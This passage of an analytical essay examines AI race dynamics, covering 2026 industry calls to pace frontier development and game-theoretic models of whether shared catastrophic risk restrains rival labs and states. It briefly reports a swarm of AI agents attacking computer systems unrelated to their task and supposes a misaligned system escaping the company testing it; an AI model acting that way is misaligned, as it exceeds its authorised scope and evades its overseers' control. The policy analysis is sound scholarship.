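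Company leaders followed on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Musk had written that "Dario is right", Sam Altman had agreed that AI development needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct.

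Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. He told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that the industry had to put egos and competition aside. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, so Amodei wants the US government to exempt such agreements, as *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports.

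Taken at face value, the calls are strong evidence against Barnett's view. But there are good reasons for the suspicion built into competition law. When the leading companies in an industry ask for limits, the limits may keep newcomers out and profits up. This is an example of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets the government to make rules that serve the industry. Fudenberg and Koh cite two critics, Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

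Others were suspicious of the timing. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid harsher rules written by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

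AI companies and their investors have also done plenty of lobbying against strict AI laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to fight such laws. A company can consistently oppose a state law and want an international agreement. But the companies' political activity before the summer of 2026, taken alone, gave good reason to agree with Barnett.

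The theory that the leaders want to protect their position explains some endorsements better than others. If Karpf is right that Anthropic was ahead, a rule that kept every company in its current position would help Anthropic but hurt OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. Musk had refused to join earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. All four companies might still benefit from rules that only large companies could afford to follow, so their agreement doesn't settle whether they are acting out of self-interest.

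Companies' sacrifices are better evidence than their requests. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve its security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) adds that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model to improve future ones. Six weeks is a real setback in a race measured in months, and Anthropic accepted it without any promise that its rivals would do the same.

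The delay also shows that some restraint is possible under competition. A company that is ahead has room for some caution, and it may want that caution out of self-interest, as Barnett would predict. Barnett's explanation also fits Amodei's change of mind, because it came after he learned new facts. Amodei still thinks that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

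But if only the facts had mattered, Amodei could have slowed his own company to the pace he thought best. Instead he asked for coordination. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown would provide the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". On his own, he has so far announced a six-week delay. Competition is the most obvious reason for the difference. Shulman had guessed that leaders like Amodei would want an extra year or two, and had also expected Amodei's rejection of a complete pause.

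The evidence from 2026 favours Shulman on whether some developers would choose a slower pace if their rivals did too. It is weaker on how much slower they would go, since the companies haven't agreed on a figure and could still back away from one that proved expensive. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals were received coolly outside his own company.

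Apart from the question of sincerity, Barnett's test can show only what AI companies want as a group, but his larger claim was about the best pace for society. Like the ten companies considered earlier, they may agree on a pace without accounting for most of the harm and benefit to everyone else. That pace might be too fast for the public or, if AI would soon cure many diseases, too slow. Karpf therefore asks who should set the pace, and thinks it shouldn't be Amodei. Amodei partly agrees, having warned in his November essay against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

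## Rivals who would share the same catastrophe

The argument's fourth premise is that competition does not cancel a developer's selfish reason to be careful. The leaders of several AI companies seem to doubt this, since they say they want to slow down but want their rivals to slow down too. Theorists have studied the problem with games in which each side chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. Some of these games end in a race even though a catastrophe would hurt every player. Much depends on whether one player can make a catastrophe less likely by holding back.

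### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of a race to build powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this risk, because those teams never finish their AIs.

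Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. A team without rivals would therefore choose complete safety, so all the risk comes from competition.

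Suppose first that the teams don't know anyone's skill, not even their own. If one of them lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the danger in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. They take more care if skill matters more than haste, if they dislike each other less, or if there are fewer of them.

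Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. These are the resulting chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means that the most skilled possible team could beat the least skilled one even while taking every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
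| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 12% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, since it will probably lose otherwise. When everyone's skill is public, a strong team may have to take risks too. If its lead in skill is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because any more care would slow it enough for the runner-up to gain by overtaking it.

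More teams usually, but not always, mean more danger. With an enmity of 0.1 and teams that know only their own skill, the risk is 10 percent with two teams and 3 percent with five, because only weak teams take big risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Enmity is what a team loses if a rival succeeds instead of it, divided by what it loses if there is a disaster instead of its own success. A team that considers a disaster ten times as bad as defeat has an enmity of 0.1, even if it hates its rivals. So in the model, fear of a shared disaster can restrain competitors. Five teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, run a 60 percent risk of disaster if they consider defeat as bad as disaster, and no risk if they consider disaster ten times as bad as defeat.

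Premise 4 therefore requires that a disaster hurt each team much more than losing the race would, not just that it hurt everyone.

### How likely doom has to be

Some people think a race is unavoidable even if the catastrophe would be far worse than losing. Hunter Ash, who opposes efforts to stop AI progress, compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its ability to retaliate deters attacks. But building a superintelligent AI and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival secretly builds one that works, there is no time to build another in response. Ash concludes that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

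*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Ash's argument and answers it with a small model. W is the gain from winning the race with an AI that stays under control, and D is the loss if the winner's AI escapes control and dooms everyone. The chance of doom is p if anyone builds. Losing to a rival whose AI stays under control means a loss of W. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. If neither builds, nothing changes.

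Here are one side's average results when D is nine times W, with W set to 1:

| Who builds | Average result | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side only | (1 − p)W − pD | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both sides | −pD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| The rival only | −(1 − p)W − pD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

With a 5 percent chance of doom, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 percent chance, building is still better if the rival builds, but pausing is better if the rival pauses. That is a stag hunt. The game changes where building alone is worth exactly nothing:

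p = W/(W + D)

When D is nine times W, a 10 percent chance of doom is enough, and when D is 99 times W, 1 percent is enough. Ash's figure of 50 percent is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

The teacher notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more, and concludes that AI leaders should think an agreement is possible in principle. This depends on how much they want to win. The chief executive in the last section valued staying alive at 100 and leading the field at 30, so his threshold for an agreement would be a 23 percent chance of doom. One reader of the essay remarked that a decision-maker may hope AI will save him from dying of old age, which would make winning quickly worth a great deal to him.

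The game can also stop being a dilemma at low risks if losing the race is much less bad than winning is good. Suppose the loser ends up no worse off than before and D is still nine times W. Both sides then prefer a race to a mutual pause whenever the chance of doom is below about 5 percent. They would race because they thought it worth the risk, and an agreement to stop would make both worse off by their own standards.

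The teacher notes that W/(W + D) doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, and takes this as a further reply to Ash. A side that considers breaking a mutual pause isn't in danger of losing to a rival who has stopped. But it doesn't know in advance that the rival will stop, and then the cost of losing matters very much. In the teacher's model, pausing is the better bet only if the chance that the rival will also pause is greater than

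(1 − p)W/(pD)

When D is nine times W and the chance of doom is 20 percent, pausing is worthwhile for each side only if it thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If the chance of doom is 11 percent, just above the point where the game changes, that threshold is 90 percent. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold in the 20 percent case rises from 44 to 62 percent. Ash's worry about losing therefore makes a mutual pause harder to reach, but not impossible. The teacher agrees that the hard part is for each side to be sure the other will pause.

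In this model, private and collective interests can also be far apart even when doom would hurt both sides equally. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss, so the two sides together can never gain from building. Collectively, they should refuse to build if there is any risk of doom, but if D is nine times W, each has a selfish reason to build as long as the risk is below 10 percent. The model leaves out benefits to everyone, such as cures and cheap goods, which would give both sides a common reason to build.

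### Two states and a moratorium

Governments face the same choice when they consider a *moratorium*, an agreed halt to some kind of AI development. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has objected that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when a selfish state would want one anyway.

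In their model, two states are developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically useful mental work. Each state can race or pause. If a state races and wins, its ASI has a 15 percent chance of escaping control. A state that pauses makes its system completely safe. A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is now the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. If an ASI escapes control, each state loses C.

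The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and a number σ, which measures technological uncertainty, is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its average result is 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, and its average result is

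0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. Beyond that point, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too.

If the rival is racing, a state that pauses keeps an 18 percent chance of a safe win but leaves the rival an 82 percent chance of winning dangerously. Pausing is then better than racing only when C is above about 8.9. Above that level, pausing is best whatever the rival does, which makes this a harmony game. Between 1.6 and 8.9 it is a stag hunt, and below 1.6 both states race.

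The two thresholds are far apart because the effect of a state's choice on the risk depends on what its rival does. Racing when the rival pauses raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent, while pausing when the rival races lowers it only from 15 to 12.3 percent. When the rival races, the catastrophe therefore has to be much worse before the reduction is worth giving up a good chance of winning.

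For equally capable states, with s as the chance that a racing winner keeps control, the general formulas are:

- A mutual pause is stable if C > W(1 − e^(−B))/(2(1 − s)) − 1.
- Pausing is always best if C > sW(e^B − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1.

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much speed a state gains by racing. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build ASI. In the formulas, more uncertainty reduces the advantage of racing, so a state racing against one that pauses wins only 68 percent of the time.

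The thresholds also change when one state is ahead. Keep W at 1 and σ at 0.1, and let C be 2:

| Leader's lead | Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Leader pauses even against a racing rival if C is above | Laggard joins a pause if C is above | Result when C is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | 73% | 4.3 | 2.8 | Both race |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 | Leader pauses, laggard races |

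A state that is far ahead can be careful and still probably win, while its rival can hardly win without gambling. When the lead is small, the leader would join a pause but the laggard wouldn't, and the leader won't pause alone for fear of being overtaken. The two states share the danger equally in every row, so sharing it doesn't by itself give them the same interest in caution.

The pause in this model still ends with one of the states having a safe ASI. If a pause instead meant that nobody built ASI, a state that broke it would win for certain. If each state also thought a world without ASI was halfway between winning and losing, as in the philosophy teacher's model, a mutual pause would be stable only when C was above about 2.3.

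Even so, if the catastrophe might be extinction, it doesn't seem extravagant to assume that it would be two or three times as bad as winning is good. But in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper, Roussel and colleagues concede that the great powers don't seem to have crossed the threshold. They infer this from how much is being invested and how competitively governments talk.

If states are racing, that doesn't prove they think ASI is worth the danger, because each may be racing only because it expects the other to. Equally capable states may race for any C up to 8.9, since racing remains an equilibrium in the stag hunt. We can't tell from investment figures which explanation is right, but a credible promise from the rival would lead a state to stop only if it was racing because it expected the rival to race.

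Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly appreciate how harmful a loss of control would be. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump later cancelled the American executive order they cite. More concern among researchers and voters doesn't necessarily change how much risk a government would accept to win.

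### What there is to win

The winner's advantage matters about as much as the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, equally capable states can sustain a mutual pause when C is above 0.8, and pausing is always best when C is above 5.9. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because it makes catastrophe much more likely and because cooperation could deliver most of the same benefits. The models don't support a conclusion that strong, since a state that expects its rival to race may still do better by racing.

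Those who favour a race usually think W is very large. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind in AI might be "permanently left behind", which would make any arms-control agreement unstable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that this belief also makes a race more dangerous, because a state might start a war to stop its rival from gaining a decisive military advantage through ASI. They add that a race would increase the risk of losing control of ASI and could undermine liberal democracy. They therefore think that states that care about survival face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

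They are right that W and the danger can rise together. But a larger W still makes it more tempting to break a mutual pause, so the result depends on which rises faster. If racing were worth twice as much and only slightly riskier, Aschenbrenner's argument would be stronger than theirs.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes a similar pattern. Its first model of the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. New weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks, such as misalignment.

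### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the size of the catastrophe does not affect their decisions, because both would suffer it no matter which deployed first.

Suppose deployment costs 10. A working AGI is worth 50 to the first state to deploy one and nothing to the other. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and an unsafe one costs each state 500. On average, the state that deploys first gets

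0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −70

and the other gets

−0.2 × 500 = −100

Both results are terrible, but it is better to be first. If each state lost 5,000 in the catastrophe instead, the results would be −970 and −1,000. Being first would still be better by 30, so making the catastrophe ten times worse gives neither state more reason to wait.

Write V for the value of a working AGI, I for the cost of deployment and π for the chance that the AGI is safe. If the winner takes everything, a state prefers being first to being second when V is greater than

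I/π

which is 12.5 in the example. But deployment is worth its cost and its risk to that state only when V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

which is 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*. A state in this region deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival is first.

Tan emphasises that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. It grows because the upper limit rises while the lower limit stays at 12.5. States would therefore deploy for the same prizes as before, but more of those deployments would be bad bets.

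The crucial assumption is that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AGI if the first state doesn't. If both states waited, each would get 0 instead of −70. A state that expected its rival to wait would therefore lose by deploying, and would lose more the worse the catastrophe was. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, but Tan says that in his model the race is already under way and the opponent's acceleration is the default, so each state expects the other to defect. He also contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting preserves the peace and a more destructive war is therefore a stronger deterrent.

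What matters to a selfish state is how much its own choice changes the total risk. It should hurry if

value of better prospects > (risk if it hurries − risk if it waits) × cost of the catastrophe

In Tan's example, the better prospects from hurrying are worth 30. If the rival will certainly create the same risk anyway, hurrying adds no risk, so the catastrophe does not affect the choice. If the rival will wait as long as this state does, hurrying adds the full 20 percentage points of risk. The expected loss is then 100, far more than the 30 gained.

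The catastrophe cancels out of a state's decision only if the state is practically sure its rival will go ahead, and a state usually can't be certain of that. Suppose a state would definitely be first if it deployed now. If the catastrophe would be a loss of 500, the state should wait when it sees more than a 30 percent chance that its rival would hold back too. If the loss would be 5,000, a 3 percent chance is enough.

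The timing of the rival's deployment also matters. Tan assumes that longer safety research makes AGI safer. If the risk is 37 percent after five years of research and shrinks at a constant rate, it is 30 percent after six. So if a state held back and this delayed both deployments by that extra year, the risk would fall by 7 percentage points, even though someone would still deploy eventually.

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues shows in one place when the shared harm matters and when it doesn't. Suppose it is worth 100 to a country to develop AGI first and 20 to come second. If both proceed at the same pace, each has an even chance, but if only one hurries, its chance is 80 percent. Any hurrying costs both countries c. A country whose rival is careful gains 24 on average by hurrying, so it should be careful if c is more than 24. In the general formula, x is the careful country's chance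 of being first when only the other hurries, and A and B are the values of coming first and second:

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If the rival is already hurrying, this country gets 60 − c by hurrying and 36 − c by being careful. The harm, c, is the same either way, so the country does better by hurrying however large c is. Abraham and colleagues' model therefore already includes Tan's cancellation, but only for a country that expects its rival to hurry.

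Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries might choose differently if a second hurried programme made the catastrophe more likely. If the second programme doubled the expected harm, the stag hunt would become a harmony game, as it did for the two companies at the start.

The same change has a large effect in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The teacher assumes that the first superintelligent AI can defeat any later one or keep anyone from building it, so only the winner's mistakes matter. In a reply to a reader, the teacher allows that a loser's AI might also cause doom. If each side's AI had an independent chance p of doing so, pausing would be best against any rival once p exceeded W/D, which is about 11 percent when D is nine times W. The game would then be a stag hunt only when p was between 10 and 11 percent.

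Whether shared danger can restrain a selfish developer, even without trust between rivals, therefore depends partly on what the first powerful system does. If it quickly takes control of the world, for good or ill, a developer who holds back changes only who builds it. If many powerful systems coexist, each careless one adds some danger. Today's AI companies release competing systems within months of each other, which is closer to the second case, although a later system might be able to shut out its rivals.

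A developer may not hold back even when his choices add to the danger, because each choice may add very little, as when the chief executive skipped a month of tests. The comparison in *AI as a Trojan horse race* gives him another reason to hesitate if the harm would reach him first, but extinction would soon reach his rivals too.

Even a state with no rival to fear would deploy earlier than is best for the two states together. In Tan's example, a state that counted only its own loss of 500 would deploy once AGI was worth more than 137.5 to it. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until it was worth 262.5. A promise from each state to act as if it had no rival would remove the suicide region but not this gap.

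### Rivals who each think they are safer

Tan's calculation changes again if a state believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own chance of success is 80 percent and its rival's is 70 percent. With a catastrophe that costs 500, it still expects −70 if it deploys first, but now expects −150 if the rival does. The shared danger no longer cancels out and instead gives the state a reason to hurry, which gets stronger as the catastrophe gets worse.

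Tan calls the extra incentive the *saviour premium*. It equals the loss from the catastrophe multiplied by the supposed difference in safety, here 500 × 0.1 = 50. Since deployment costs only 10, this state would rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even if a working AGI were worth nothing to it. Katja Grace's runner on thin ice reasons the same way when he sprints because he thinks he would do it more carefully than Bob.

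According to Tan, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI have all justified competing at the frontier by suggesting that the world would be safer with them there than with only their rivals. One of them may be right, but two rivals can't each be safer than the other. If each believes it is the safer one, they will both hurry.

The belief also makes a mutual pause harder to reach. When the two states were equally safe, each needed to see only a 30 percent chance that the other would hold back. A state that thinks it is 10 percentage points safer needs to see a 53 percent chance. If the catastrophe were far worse, equally safe states would need almost no assurance, but this state would still need at least a one-in-three chance.

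This reason for racing depends on a factual claim about which state is more careful. A fair comparison of the two states' safety work could show at least one of them that it had no such reason to hurry. The comparison would be more useful than better evidence about the size of the catastrophe, since both states may already believe it would be enormous.

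## Restraint between rivals over time

Each side in the last section's games chooses only once. AI companies keep choosing for years, and they can see at least some of what their rivals do. A company that slows down can speed up again if nobody follows, and one that breaks an understanding with its rivals has to expect them to respond. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft that discusses models of arms races, points out that only a model that runs over time can show whether the threat of mutual defection would keep both sides cooperating.

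Some company leaders say they would cooperate if they could. In January 2026, months before the public calls for pacing, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed but said it would be very hard to enforce. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes coordination so hard. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they extend the question to firms that can change their speed at any time.

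### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past progress, so a racing firm gains one unit a year. The *safety threshold* represents the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared. It rises more slowly than a racing firm's capability, at a fixed speed g that neither firm can change.

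There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The yearly rate of disasters, called the *hazard*, depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because systems that are already too capable stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

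Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. It discounts future profits at rate r. Development itself costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is fear of the disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the *racing* strategy always goes at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, tied firms race up to the threshold and then rise with it at speed g. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, unless it is so far behind that they would rather keep racing. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response, which may be to slow down and let the other firm catch up.

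### When pacing pays

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, r is 15 percent and the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. Two tied firms on the threshold each earn $1 billion a year. If they pace forever, their profits grow by 5 percent a year, and each firm is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = $10 billion.

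If they race forever, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until the disaster. With a hazard of h, each firm is then worth

1/(r − (α − β) + h) = 1/(0.05 + h)

which is less than $10 billion if the hazard is above 5 percent a year. Beyond that point, both firms would rather pace together than race together.

But neither firm can choose for both. Consider a firm that is on the threshold, earns $1 billion a year and is one unit ahead of its rival. If it slows to the speed of the threshold, the rival catches up in two years. What the leader's decision is worth, in billions of dollars, depends on what happens then:

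| Hazard | Leader never slows | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.0 | 9.1 | Racing |
| 8% | 7.7 | 7.4 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 6.1 | 9.1 | Pacing |

At 3 percent, the leader does best to keep racing whatever its rival would do. At 8 percent, it should slow down only if it expects the rival to pace, rather than race on, after catching up. At 12 percent, two safe years are worth more to the leader than its lead, even if a race follows.

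With a constant hazard, the three regions are:

- Only racing is an equilibrium if h < (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5 percent here.
- Both are equilibria if h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.
- Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not if h > (1 − g)α, which is 10 percent here.

The lower limit is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together, and the upper limit is what a leader gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard varies with the distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the varying hazard.

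The middle region is a stag hunt played over time. The region above it is more surprising, because in Tan's two-state model in the last section, making the catastrophe worse gave neither state more reason to wait. Tan's reasoning would still hold here for a firm that was level with a rival certain to race forever. Slowing down would lose it profits without reducing the danger, since the rival would push the frontier forward anyway. But at a hazard of 12 percent, the rival has no good reason to race forever. If the first firm stops, the rival is alone in front and the whole danger depends on what it does next, so it does better to slow down too. The first firm can therefore rely to some extent on its rival's fear of the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is an equilibrium at high hazards and that racing in all circumstances is not, but they don't show that pacing is the only possible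 behaviour.

Whether firms restrain themselves also depends on where they start. With a hazard of 8 percent, tied firms that are already above the threshold will wait for it to catch up only if that takes no more than about 2.3 years. With a hazard of 12 percent, they will wait up to 3.9 years. If it would take longer, they would lose too much growth and face too much danger by waiting, so they race until the disaster happens. Self-interest might therefore restrain companies that are slightly too far ahead of safety research but not those that are much too far ahead.

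### Faster safety research

When safety research speeds up, firms lose less by keeping pace with it. If the threshold rose at three quarters of racing speed instead of half, the two limits in the example would fall to 2.5 and 5 percent, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 8 percent.

This depends on the hazard jumping to 8 percent as soon as a firm passes the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, faster safety research also makes the race itself safer, because the racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing still becomes easier to sustain, but that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm. With the example's profits and discount rate, racing always remains an equilibrium if the yearly hazard rises by less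 than 1 percentage point for each unit of capability above the threshold. Better safety research can make pacing more attractive to both firms, yet each may still race because it expects the other to.

Patience helps in a similar way. When the hazard rises with the distance covered, the danger is greatest late in a race, and a patient firm gives that danger more weight than a firm that discounts the future heavily.

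### What a rival cannot see

A firm can respond only to what it observes, and AI companies develop and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms whose new models stay hidden for a fixed time. A firm that has been pacing can then start to race in secret. If its models stay hidden for L years, it has built a lead of (1 − g)L by the time its rival notices. The rival can start racing too, but it can't catch up.

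How much secrecy pacing can survive depends on the hazard. For two tied firms with the same profits as before, the longest delays are:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.1% | 10 weeks |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, because even a small head start is enough to tempt them to race. An outside evaluator working inside each company and reporting on its unreleased models would shorten the delay before a rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is.

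These figures may also be too hopeful, because they leave out any risk from a hidden model before its release. A misaligned system might escape from the company testing it, and a secret race could then end in disaster before the rival could respond.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival had just stopped at that same point. This limit can be close to where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. It is only 15 percent further in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where better technology lowers costs, but can be more than 80 percent further in another, where firms compete for shares of a prize.

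If firms are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. If they learn faster, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

A firm may also suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, the firms might stop immediately or race forever. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in transparency can make matters worse, although larger improvements eventually help. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to find out, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

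### What the firms leave out

The two firms in the example care only about their own profits. They race when the hazard is 3 percent a year, because for them 5 percentage points of extra growth outweigh a 3 percent chance of losing everything. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths in the first year is 240 million.

Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted society's losses. If each firm counted a loss to others as large as its own, the disaster would weigh twice as much in its decision, and the limits of 5 and 10 percent would fall to 2.5 and 5 percent. If it counted a loss 99 times as large as its own, they would fall to 0.05 and 0.1 percent. Counting the benefits that other people get from faster progress would raise the limits again, but only slightly if the disaster were extinction.

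When the firms do pace at the threshold, they are about as careful as society could want. Pacing carries no risk in this model, so going slower would delay the benefits of AI without making anyone safer. Self-interest can therefore lead firms to about the level of caution that society wants, but only because the model has a threshold below which AI is perfectly safe.

Even cooperation between the firms doesn't always keep them below that threshold. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms cooperate by taking turns, with one racing past the threshold while the other waits, which puts everyone else at risk. For some hazards in the middle region, both firms earn more this way than by pacing, because each profits from its long periods in the lead. With the example's other numbers unchanged, this would be possible at a hazard of 6 percent if the firms discounted the future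 at 12 percent instead of 15.

### Prizes, shared danger and impatience

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan asks how much of the danger comes from rivalry and how much from companies' neglect of the harm they do to each other. In the paper's model, three labs go through a *takeoff period*, which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides once what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

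Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a lab that goes slowly knows more by the time its models become dangerous. A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances of winning it.

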